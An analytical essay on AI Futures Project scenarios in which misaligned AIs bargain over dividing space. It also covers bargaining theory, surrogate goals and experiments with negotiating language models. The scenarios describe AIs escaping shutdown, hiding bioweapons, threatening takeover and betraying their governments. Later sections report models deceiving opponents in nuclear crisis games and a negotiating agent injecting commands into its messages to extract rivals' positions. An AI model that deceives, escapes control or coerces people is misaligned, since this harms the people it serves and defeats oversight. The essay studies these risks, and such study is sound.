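Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any of the governments hosting Agent-4. Together, the two AIs ask for more than their strength alone would justify. Elara-3 accepts because it wants to avoid mass death and, like the humans it represents, prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything.

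### From switched-off datacentres to Consensus-1

Elara-3 does not need the other two AIs, so mutual dependence cannot sustain this second bargain. With America's computing power, Elara-3 might soon be able to destroy the other two. This is Fearon's problem of shifting power, and America eases it by agreeing to an arms control treaty that stops AI development, at first by very crude means.

1. At the start of 2028, the countries in the treaty shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. They also cut the high-speed cables between the chips still running, so that nobody can use them to train AI. Inspectors from several countries watch these datacentres.
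2. Operators then fit large datacentres with tamper-resistant "server verifiers", which let auditors confirm that no training is taking place. They can now reconnect the cables.
3. By spring, factories are producing chips that can run only Consensus-1, the AI that the three rivals have designed together. Datacentres gradually reopen, but the ban on AI research continues.
4. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a "speed limit" on AI development replaces the ban.

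Only 13 per cent of AI computing power had been serving outside customers, so companies can keep many services going by rationing them. The economy still suffers badly, and some people talk of abandoning the treaty. All three AIs advise their governments to stay in it.

The first stage could also leave a lot of computing power hidden. Intelligence agencies hope to keep it below 5 per cent of the total, but even that would be half as much as the 10 per cent that stays on legally, and whoever owned it could still train AI. America also has to carry out mass surveillance to make sure that Agent-4 is not stockpiling more biological weapons. Until Consensus-1 is in place, the deal could collapse at any time, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep their takeover plan ready.

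The deal holds after 2028. Over the following decades, Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for their parts of space, and Elara-3 helps America overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes. Only then do China's leaders realise that Deep-2 betrayed them.

### Who knows about the deal

As in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the aligned AI reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which accepts the terms. Everyone else sees only an arms control treaty. Veld clarified in the comments that even Consensus-1 is public knowledge, and that only its instruction to divide up space is secret.

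In November, America's closest allies received votes on the committee that oversees American AI, to use on questions such as whether America should gain a decisive advantage over other countries. The deal to divide the universe seems to qualify, but only the highest levels of the American government know about it. The allies benefit from Elara-3's quarter of space, but they have not agreed to give up the rest.

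Another commenter wondered why other countries would sign, since they would surely be suspicious when America suddenly gave up its lead, and some might suspect that Elara-3 was misaligned. Veld agreed that they would be suspicious but thought they had little choice, because without a treaty they would face either war or a superintelligent America. He added that all the AIs would be using superhuman powers of persuasion to urge them to sign. That argument depends heavily on one of the assumptions he had strengthened since *AI 2027*.

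### The doubts of Veld and Kokotajlo

Veld was surprised that a story so different from *AI 2027* ended so much like its slowdown ending. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many countries, but both ran into problems. He says he "stole" the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and he can't tell whether its return shows a lack of imagination or something real about the situation.

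The resemblance is weak evidence that rival AIs would choose a joint successor, because Veld borrowed the idea and worked with two people who had helped invent it. Descendent, the successor in Özcan and colleagues' scenario, is not a clear test either, because it also came after *AI 2027*. The evidence would be stronger if someone who had never read *AI 2027* arrived at the same solution.

Veld also found it plausible that the deal would collapse, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would attempt a takeover and a world war would follow. He could not say which outcome was more likely, and he chose the one where the deal holds largely because it was easier to model.

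Kokotajlo liked the scenario but thought that so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty, all within a few months, was "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought America might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. He still took the sequence seriously because similar things often happen in the project's tabletop exercises.

### What happens in the tabletop exercises

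On its *About Us* page, AI Futures Project invites other groups to run the exercise themselves or have its team run it. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes playing the AI. About a dozen people sat around a table, with roles that included the American President and the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace of *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

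Another participant described two games with opposite results. In one, a capable American government that feared AI takeover led an international pause, similar to the proposal in *AI 2040*, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the capable and worried government, and the AIs won easily. China had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and did not care about takeover, and it could not even win over trading partners such as Brazil.

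The second game partly supports Kokotajlo's suspicion that America would keep racing. In Veld's scenario, other countries get America to negotiate only because two AIs with terrible weapons back them and Elara-3 advises a deal.

AIs built on the same model also often came into conflict in that game because their operators had given them different system prompts (standing instructions). The five largest groups of AIs with shared goals still held about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, so a deal among a few parties, as in Veld's scenario, could have covered most of that power.

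In a different exercise, every AI was misaligned, and all of them refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control those successors. Such restraint is fragile unless the AIs can bind one another to it, since an AI that holds back alone may lose to a rival that does not.

Veld's premise that Agent-4 would escape before a shutdown also has a parallel in the game that opens *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. In the game, an AI goes openly rogue and countries take several months to unplug all the servers. By then, a very intelligent AI is hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that this AI would probably beat everyone else.

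None of these accounts describes AIs negotiating a division of space, so they support the pace of Veld's scenario better than its central bargain. The format also makes deals between AIs look easier than they might be. One person may play several AIs at once, as in the game with a worried China, and a player who decides for both sides of a bargain doesn't need to persuade anyone or guard against cheating. Another participant in the project's exercises wished the outcomes depended less on quick judgements by whoever ran the game. Adler admitted that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than his.

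### Objections from readers

A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove their strength to Elara-3, although they have been hiding their weapons. Veld answered that secrecy no longer matters much by December, because the two AIs plan to attack immediately if there is no deal, leaving Elara-3 too little time to disarm them or prepare a defence. He accepted that not warning Elara-3 would be slightly better for them, but said their chances in a war are low enough to make the risk worthwhile.

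Others thought Veld had neglected the struggle over chips. In a more technical draft, he had estimated that cyberattacks would slow AI progress by about 10 per cent. One reader expected a much larger slowdown, since attackers could also target power supplies and employees. If so, America's lead in computing power is less secure, and the other side has less reason to settle quickly.

The same reader doubted that any ban on AI development could last, because a lone researcher with old equipment might eventually improve a freely available model until it matched Agent-4. The problem is worse in this scenario because Agent-4 itself is freely available. Its copies may all want the deal to succeed, but inspectors cannot count them or check what each one is doing.

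On LessWrong, the reader who doubted that "ownership" would mean much at the scale of galaxies also asked how AIs would come to control resources. Companies control resources at present, and they grow by attracting investors and public support. Another reader replied that an AI would gain control once enough military power was loyal to it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could then build their own chip factories when Consensus-1 allowed it. Humans would keep trading within their quarter, and companies would pay for the right to mine asteroids, for example.

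If ownership depends on force in this way, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are taking a considerable risk. Their threats are most useful in December 2027, but they receive no part of space until decades later. By then Consensus-1 controls most of the world's AI chips, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 can collect their shares only if they designed it correctly.

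## Who gets how much, and what threats do to the division

In two of the scenarios, a loyal AI bargains for humans, but they divide space in opposite ways. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Safer-4 and America are the stronger side and get most of space. China's misaligned AI gets "some resources in the depth of space", according to the summary on the AI 2027 website. In AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three quarters of space, even though they would probably lose a war against America.

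Each split is reasonable given what the loyal AI wants. Safer-4 expects America to want colonies all over the universe one day, so every galaxy it gives away is a loss to its side. Elara-3 cares more about what people fear now, such as mass death, and would accept a small share of space for the sake of safety. The misaligned AIs in both stories want as much space as they can get and have little interest in the Earth.

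### How the human side's values change the split

An example shows roughly how much these preferences matter. Its only number from the scenario is the 10 per cent chance of victory that Agent-4 and Deep-2 give themselves.

Let s be the share of space that goes to the two misaligned AIs, counted as one party. They value space linearly, so twice as much is twice as good. War gives them a 10 per cent chance of getting all of it, so war is worth 0.1 to them. Nash's rule picks the s that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with war.

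Suppose first that the human side also values space linearly and that war does no damage. War is worth 0.9 to humans, so the two war values add up to 1 and a deal creates no gain to divide. Only s = 0.1 leaves neither side worse off than war would. If destruction lowers war's value to humans from 0.9 to 0.7, peace preserves 0.2. The rule then maximises (s − 0.1) × (0.3 − s), which divides that gain equally and gives s = 0.2.

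The result changes a lot if most of what humans value is on the Earth, which the AIs are willing to leave alone. Suppose the human side values a deal at 0.9 for the Earth plus 0.1 × √(1 − s) for its share of space. The square root means that each extra bit of space is worth less than the last. War is still worth 0.7 to humans, so they would now rather give up every galaxy than fight. The rule maximises (s − 0.1) × (0.2 + 0.1√(1 − s)), which gives the AIs about 96% of space (s ≈ 0.96).

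| What the human side values | Value of war to humans | AIs' share of space |
|---|---|---|
| Space, linearly, with no damage from war | 0.9 | 10 per cent |
| Space, linearly | 0.7 | 20 per cent |
| Space, with diminishing returns | 0.7 | 31 per cent |
| Mostly the Earth, with no damage from war | 0.9 | 70 per cent |
| Mostly the Earth | 0.7 | 96 per cent |

The third row keeps the square root but leaves out the Earth, so humans value a deal at √(1 − s). This raises the AIs' share only from 20 to 31 per cent. Most of the jump to 96 per cent therefore comes from the Earth, which humans want badly and the AIs can give up without losing anything they value.

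The AIs' strength has a smaller effect. If their chance of winning fell from 10 to 2 per cent, their share in the last row would fall only from 96 to 91 per cent. Strength matters more when both sides value space linearly, as in the second row, where raising the AIs' chance from 10 to 40 per cent would raise their share from 20 to 50 per cent. But no plausible change in strength explains why a side with a one-in-ten chance of winning would get a three-quarter share. The split in the 2026 scenario depends more on attitudes to risk and scale than on who would win.

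Elara-3 may even have bargained well, since it kept 25 per cent of space rather than the 4 per cent it would have received under the last row of the table.

It is less clear that Elara-3 was right about what humans want. With a quarter of space, people who care mostly about the Earth get 0.9 + 0.1 × √0.25 = 0.95, which is much better than war at 0.7. People who value space linearly get only 0.25 and should prefer to fight. Safer-4 bargains for what its masters will want later, and a future civilisation spread across many galaxies might be closer to the second group. AI Futures Project seems aware of this, since its scenario ends with humanity achieving great things but shut out of three quarters of its potential.

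The example also assumes that Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay together. Elara-3 could have tried to divide them by offering Deep-2 60 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent it gets under the three-way deal, and keeping 40 per cent for humans. Deep-2 and Elara-3 would both have gained. However, Agent-4 would still have had its viruses and its copies in more than a dozen countries, and no reason not to use them. Elara-3 could not safely have left Agent-4 out of the deal without disarming it first.

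### Why weapons pay even if nobody uses them

Nash's 1950 rule takes the disagreement point as given, but in his 1953 model the parties choose it. Each side first picks a threat, which it has to carry out if the talks fail. They then bargain, knowing both threats.

When the prize is worth 1 and both sides value it linearly, Nash's rule gives side A a share of (1 + dA − dB)/2, where dA and dB are what disagreement is worth to each side. In the second row of the table, the AIs get (1 + 0.1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.2. Making disagreement worse for B raises A's share, and making it equally worse for A lowers A's share by the same amount. A threat therefore increases the share of the side making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

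Suppose the AIs develop viruses that lower the value of war to humans from 0.7 to 0.5. The AIs' share rises from 20 to 30 per cent, even though nobody has released the viruses. Even if a war with viruses were destructive enough to halve what the AIs could expect to win, their share would still rise to 27.5 per cent.

Agent-4 follows this logic in the AI Futures Project scenario. It spreads to other countries to improve both its chance of taking over and its position if it has to make a deal.

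America can make only a limited threat in return, because war is already worth only 0.1 to the AIs. Making their defeat certain would reduce that to 0 and raise the value of war to humans to 0.8. The AIs' share would then fall from 20 to 10 per cent. They would still get something because humans would lose 0.2 even in a certain victory. America could make a stronger threat if it could do something the AIs consider worse than defeat.

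When both sides do have something to lose, they can end up in an arms race. If A and B each build weapons that would leave the other 0.2 worse off, the effects cancel out and the division stays the same. But both have spent resources on the weapons, and a failure of the talks would now be much more destructive.

Nash's model assumes that the parties have to carry out their threats. In practice, releasing a virus after the talks have failed may do the threatener no good, so an opponent may doubt the threat. A threatener can remove this doubt by binding itself in advance. This works well if only one side does it, but is dangerous if both do.

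### The race to commit first

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or die. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down.

Suppose two equally strong AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 units of a resource. Each can insist on 60 or be ready to yield. If both are ready to yield, each gets 50. If both insist, they fight, and each ends up with the equivalent of 10. The first number in each cell below is A's result and the second is B's.

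| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A insists** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

If A knows that B has bound itself to insist, A does better by yielding and taking 40. Each AI therefore wants to bind itself first. If neither can see whether the other has done so, then in the stable outcome where both follow the same strategy, each insists a quarter of the time. They then fight one time in sixteen, and each can expect 47.5, a little less than it would get from an equal division.

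*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how two AIs could make incompatible demands. Each locks a successor into demanding 60 per cent, and neither can check what the other has done until both demands are final.

An AI could promise to drop its demand if it learned that the other AI's demand was incompatible with it. But *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* points out that a rival aware of this promise can demand more. Each AI may therefore prefer to make a demand it cannot take back.

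Kokotajlo worried about this in 2019. He called agents who look only at future consequences "bullies" and "cowards", because they threaten anyone who might give in, and give in to anyone who has committed first. An AI has effectively moved first if its rival learns about its commitment before choosing, mostly regardless of which of them committed earlier.

Kokotajlo thought AIs would find such commitments much easier than people do, since they could change their own code. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets but, luckily for them, could not bind herself to do it.

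The danger remains even when both AIs mean well. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of a fair demand. One uses the Nash solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

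The two standards can produce quite different divisions. When both sides value space linearly, as in the second row of the earlier table, both standards give the AIs 20 per cent. But when humans care mostly about the Earth, the Nash solution gives the AIs 96 per cent and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 83 per cent. Both sides would much prefer either division to war, but they would still fight if the AIs had sworn to punish any offer below 96 per cent and the humans had sworn to punish any demand above 83 per cent.

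The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) is much more optimistic about superintelligences (ASI). It argues that agents as stubborn as rocks have no real power, though they seem able to demand anything because nobody can reason with them. Either they are too stupid to matter, or a more intelligent being created them after making its own commitment, and others can bargain with that being instead. The post also argues that AIs have more choices than the two in the game of chicken, driving straight or swerving.

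One such choice is to refuse only some of the time. In the example above, suppose A thinks an equal division is fair and B demands 60. If A accepts with 80 per cent probability, B can expect 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, no more than it would get by asking for half, so it has no reason to be greedy. If B has made an honest mistake about what is fair, the chance of war is one in five, whereas it would be certain if A always refused.

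A's policy helps only if B knows about it before settling on a demand. Similarly, holding a creator responsible for a stubborn successor helps only if the creator expects this when it builds the successor. Superintelligences might well work out such policies before they meet, but Kokotajlo fears that they would commit themselves earlier, when they were less wise. He argued that the stakes justified much more thought, though he did not claim that disaster was the likely outcome.

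### Refusing threats, or giving in

A simple way to discourage threats is never to give in to them. Suppose an AI would gain 20 units if its threat worked, but lose 10 if it carried out the threat after a refusal. It gains on average from making the threat only if the victim gives in more than a third of the time. A victim known to give in less often than that should receive no such threats, and so would rarely be harmed for refusing.

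The usual reason to refuse a threat is to protect one's reputation. Kokotajlo noted that even a selfish child will not hand over lunch money if that would invite more bullying, but he doubted that this reasoning would protect AIs to the same extent. The stakes of a single threat could be too high, some AIs would be hard to retaliate against, and an AI might not expect to meet many other powerful agents later.

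In the 2026 scenario, these doubts apply to Elara-3. Once Consensus-1 is in control, nobody should be able to threaten America again, so Elara-3 has little need for a reputation. The year before Consensus-1 takes control is more worrying, because Agent-4 is freely available and any group that runs a copy could learn from the deal that dangerous weapons bring rewards. The treaty tries to prevent this through mass surveillance.

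Elara-3's own argument for giving in is that Agent-4 and Deep-2 do not fear retaliation the way governments do. AI Futures Project gives two reasons in a footnote. The AIs know America will soon overtake them, so merely surviving would not help them for long. They also care about scale much more than people do, so they would accept a high risk of annihilation for a chance to rule whole galaxies.

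*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as a harmful action that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. By this definition, much of what Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell Elara-3 is closer to a warning than to ordinary blackmail. Without a deal they can expect to become irrelevant, so they would attack for a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world even if Elara-3 had always refused threats.

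The viruses are harder to classify. Those that Agent-4 needs for its takeover are part of the warning, but any extra ones it prepares because Elara-3 cares whether humans die are blackmail. An AI that wanted to bargain honestly but refuse blackmail could offer what it would have offered without the extra viruses, which in the linear example is 20 per cent instead of 30. That AI would have to guess what Agent-4 would have built anyway, and a wrong guess could start a war.

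A refusal policy also has to come early enough to affect the rival's decision to arm. If America had announced in September 2027 that its AIs would never pay for peace, Agent-4 would have had less reason to acquire weapons for bargaining, though it would still have wanted them for a takeover. By December the weapons existed, so refusing could no longer affect that decision. The loyal AI then had to weigh how much refusing would help in a future dispute against a real chance that billions of people would die in this one. Elara-3's choice seems right if its estimate of the danger is accurate.

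### Making threats less harmful

Some researchers have looked for ways to reduce the damage threats do without changing who gets what. Caspar Oesterheld proposed one, now called surrogate goals, in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann gave it that name in a blog post a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make business decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless his agent withdraws from a local market. Bob can protect himself by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she burns the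 money, Bob loses nothing.

Alice is no worse off, so she has no reason to object to the surrogate goal, as she would to a vow never to give in. But she also has no reason to switch to the new threat. Bob can give her one by making his agent slightly more willing to give in to the new threat than to the old one. She must also believe that the agent really cares about her money being burned, or she will go back to the adverts.

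Elara-3 could in principle do something similar by coming to care as much about Agent-4 deliberately destroying some of its own computing power as about the release of a virus, as long as both would be equally bad for Agent-4. If their talks failed, Agent-4 would then wreck some of its own computers instead of releasing the virus. But this works only for weapons that Agent-4 has for blackmail. A surrogate goal does not deflect an attack that Agent-4 expects to benefit from, such as an attempt to take over the world.

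Surrogate goals are a kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized in 2022. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. DiGiovanni describes a safe one as a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair, such a change would avoid the war over fairness that Kokotajlo described.

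Another kind is simulated conflict. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if they cannot agree, they simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. The appendix to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* has an example close to the plot of *AI 2027*. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a joint successor, and their demands, for 50 and 80 per cent, are incompatible. One has a doomsday device and has committed to using it if the talks fail. Each agent could add a clause to its strategy to accept a less destructive outcome if the other has the same clause. If both do, the talks still fail and both agents still try to take over, but nobody sets off the device.

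#### Objections to safe Pareto improvements

The most obvious objection is that a party may demand more if failure does less harm, as people with insurance may take more risks. In the example with 100 units, suppose A and B agree that if both insist on 60, each will get 40 instead of fighting. Insisting is then never worse than yielding and sometimes better, so both will insist. The agreement prevents war, but each party gets 40, less than the 47.5 it could expect before.

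DiGiovanni therefore thinks a party should join only if doing so does not encourage the other to demand more, and considers two versions of this condition. Under the first, the other AI makes the same demand whether or not its rival joins. Under the second, which is stricter, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that its rival would not join. An AI that asks everyone for 60 per cent, but would have asked for only 50 per cent without the safety net, meets the first condition but fails the second. DiGiovanni says it is still unclear which condition rivals would insist on.

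Several other problems remain.

- The parties may favour different improvements and quarrel over which to use, which brings back the original bargaining problem.
- Each may need to check how the other would have behaved in situations that never arose. Surrogate goals could be easier to check, because a rival might only have to confirm that the AI's goals have changed.
- A change can be better than the strategies the parties started with but still worse for one of them than some other option, so they may not choose it.
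- An early commitment may rule the whole approach out. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer who forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

DiGiovanni and co-authors (2024) found conditions under which each party would choose to join. In their solution, each party does at least as well as it would by giving in completely, which is where the 40 in the example comes from. But they assumed that the parties commit independently and do not expect to be exploited by rivals that stay out. Two superintelligences that had watched each other for months might not meet these assumptions.

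DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but is not certain enough to consider work on the problem unnecessary. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports that the group held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make this more likely. Participants stressed that the ideas needed to be clearer.

#### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experiments on whether real AI systems can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 short scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead. They wanted a model to give in equally often in both versions.

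Simply explaining the idea to the models worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate steps: the model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, translated the scenario into the ordinary version, and then answered that version without seeing the original.

The researchers also used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check whether the models gave too much weight to burning money in general. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour least, by 1 to 5 per cent depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent for training.

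In early trials, some language models never gave in to threats, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust the models' instructions. The experiments used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and let them only give in or refuse. The results showed that a model can treat a harmful threat and a harmless one alike, but the experiments included no rival AI, so they did not test whether a threatener would believe the model would do so and switch to the harmless threat.

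### Bluffing, and whether inspection would stop it

Nash's rule gives a stronger side a larger share, so an AI gains by seeming stronger than it is. In the linear example, the AIs have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war and get 20 per cent of space. If they could convince Elara-3 that their chance was 30 per cent, war would seem worth 0.3 to them and 0.5 to humans, and their share would double to 40 per cent.

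Elara-3 has to decide how far to believe them. Suppose it thinks the AIs have a 10 per cent chance of winning if they are weak and a 40 per cent chance if they are strong, and it can make one final offer. They would accept 40 per cent in either case. An offer of 10 per cent leaves more for humans but leads to war if the AIs are strong. If humans value space linearly, the low offer is better as long as the AIs are less than 60 per cent likely to be strong, so Elara-3 could choose a real risk of war without making a mistake.

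If humans care mostly about the Earth, the low offer makes sense only when the AIs are less than 3 per cent likely to be strong. The fear of war makes peace much more likely, but it also makes bluffing easy. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Elara-3 already suspects that the AIs have terrible weapons, and their message confirms this. The scenario describes no attempt to count the weapons before Elara-3 gives up most of space.

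AIs might solve this problem in a way that states cannot, by inspecting each other's code or weights. An AI could perhaps learn from a rival's weights how clever the rival is, what it wants and whether it would carry out a threat. If AIs could prove their strength easily and safely, strong ones would do so, and rivals could assume that any AI that refused was weak.

The 2026 scenario suggests that inspecting an AI might reveal little about its strength in a war, which depends on weapons, allies and computers that are not in its weights. Agent-4's weights are already on the internet by December, and Elara-3 had a week in October to study Agent-4's memory and question copies of it. Elara-3 still would not learn from this how many copies of Agent-4 are running or where the viruses are.

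Inspection is also risky for the AI that allows it. A rival that held its weights could run copies to see which offers they accepted, then offer the original the least it would take. The rival might also find weaknesses to use in a war. In AI 2027, China refuses to let America examine DeepCent-2's weights because it suspects a trick, but even a government that trusted America's motives would have reason to hesitate.

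It would be safer to use a sealed computer that neither side controlled. The AIs could jointly build a small program, let it examine both of them inside the computer, and allow it to report only its estimate of who would win. The tamper-proof chips needed for Consensus-1 might make this possible, but factories have not yet made any when the deal in the 2026 scenario takes place. The program would also have to rely on each side's claims about its weapons and troops unless inspectors could check them.

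Better inspection could make the race to commit worse. Kokotajlo considered agents who can observe one another's reasoning, and concluded that they could not bluff but would be under constant pressure to commit before thinking for long. An AI that lets a rival read its reasoning shows that its threats are real, but it also shows whether it is still undecided. If it is, the rival has a reason to commit first.

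## What experiments with language models show about AI negotiators, 2025–2026

Since early 2025, researchers have had language models haggle over furniture, play out simulated nuclear crises, sign supply contracts and read each other's code. These experiments are relevant to the scenarios' assumptions about how AIs would behave, though the models are much weaker than superintelligences. In nearly all of the experiments, researchers gave the models their goals in a written prompt, and the models lost nothing real if they failed. The results are therefore a better guide to how well AIs bargain than to what risks an AI with its own goals would take.

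### Finding deals that suit both sides

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The 253 entrants came from more than 50 countries, and their agents held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. In one task, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In two others, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a job candidate, both sides could gain by trading one issue against another, as Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 do with China and space. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so differences between agents came from their prompts.

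Friendly agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they got less from each deal than other agents did. Assertive agents took more for themselves when they reached a deal but created less total value for the two sides. Before each negotiation, the overall winner worked out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition.

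The agent that claimed the most value for itself in the competition put commands into its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them for better terms. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst. Superintelligences would presumably not fall for such a crude trick, but the result shows that an AI can try to take private information from a rival instead of waiting for the rival to disclose it.

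Other researchers have studied agents that trade for consumers. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had models negotiate the prices of real products in simulated sales. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The employees could not step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

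Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of them, it randomly gave each employee either Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with equal odds. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, a difference of about an eighth of the average price. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

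In the scenarios, each party's share of space depends on its power and preferences, but in Anthropic's market the better bargainer also got more. If this holds for superintelligences, Safer-4 could get a larger share than America's strength alone would justify. Employees represented by Haiku hardly noticed their disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. The White House would find it even harder to tell whether its AI had struck a good bargain over distant galaxies.

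Long-running agreements are harder for the models. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), pairs of models negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several simulated weeks, as prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The models agreed on efficient contracts when there was little uncertainty, but in one very uncertain setting only three of nine pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. A simple program that started with ambitious demands and lowered them as the deadline approached did better.

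The models also tended to leave out clauses on what to do if something went wrong, unless the researchers prompted them to include some. Such gaps would be far more serious in the treaty that Consensus-1 enforces, although more capable AIs should be better at foreseeing problems.

Intelligence alone would not solve the problem of private information. Sajja and Zimmermann note that self-interested negotiators who keep their information to themselves generally cannot reach fully efficient agreements. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for something and a buyer would pay $50. If each holds out for a gain of $6, the seller asks for $46, the buyer offers $44, and they miss a deal that both wanted. A superintelligence would still have a reason to hold out. In the scenarios, though, war would be so destructive that the bargaining range is wide, and small exaggerations are less likely to prevent a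 deal.

### Escalation in simulated wars

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested whether models would back down when conflict became damaging. He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, and could lie about it. They then chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

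At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use on a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86 per cent | 79 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Went as far as threatening all-out nuclear attack | 64 per cent | 29 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 per cent | 7 per cent | 14 per cent |
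| Won against other models, no deadline | 100 per cent | 25 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Won against other models, with a deadline | 33 per cent | 38 per cent | 75 per cent |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, and a random accident built into the game turned it into all-out war.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. The other side reduced its aggression after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes for which Payne could observe a response. In AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario, by contrast, Elara-3 gives up three quarters of space because two rivals threaten a war that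 they would probably lose.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a player in Payne's game could make a concession but could not bind its opponent to peace in return. Elara-3 can at least get a treaty and a jointly built enforcer in return for its concessions.

The models also deceived one another, though not mainly by bluffing. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its least aggressive moves, but in the middle of the scale of aggression it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. It threatened more than it carried out only 3 per cent of the time there. Claude therefore hid how far it would go more often than it exaggerated, although bargaining theory gives an AI a reason to look stronger than it is. Its opponents could see its record but did not adjust. A rival AI that behaved like this could use peace talks as cover for an attack.

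GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

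*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varied the end date more directly. Four models played a repeated game in which they could go to war. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games and in 81 per cent of games with more than two powers. When the models knew that the game would end after ten rounds, every game ended in war. Even Anthropic's Sonnet, which never went to war in the basic game, always did when it knew the end date. Letting the players communicate made war less common, and for GPT-5 Mini it cut the rate by 45 percentage points.

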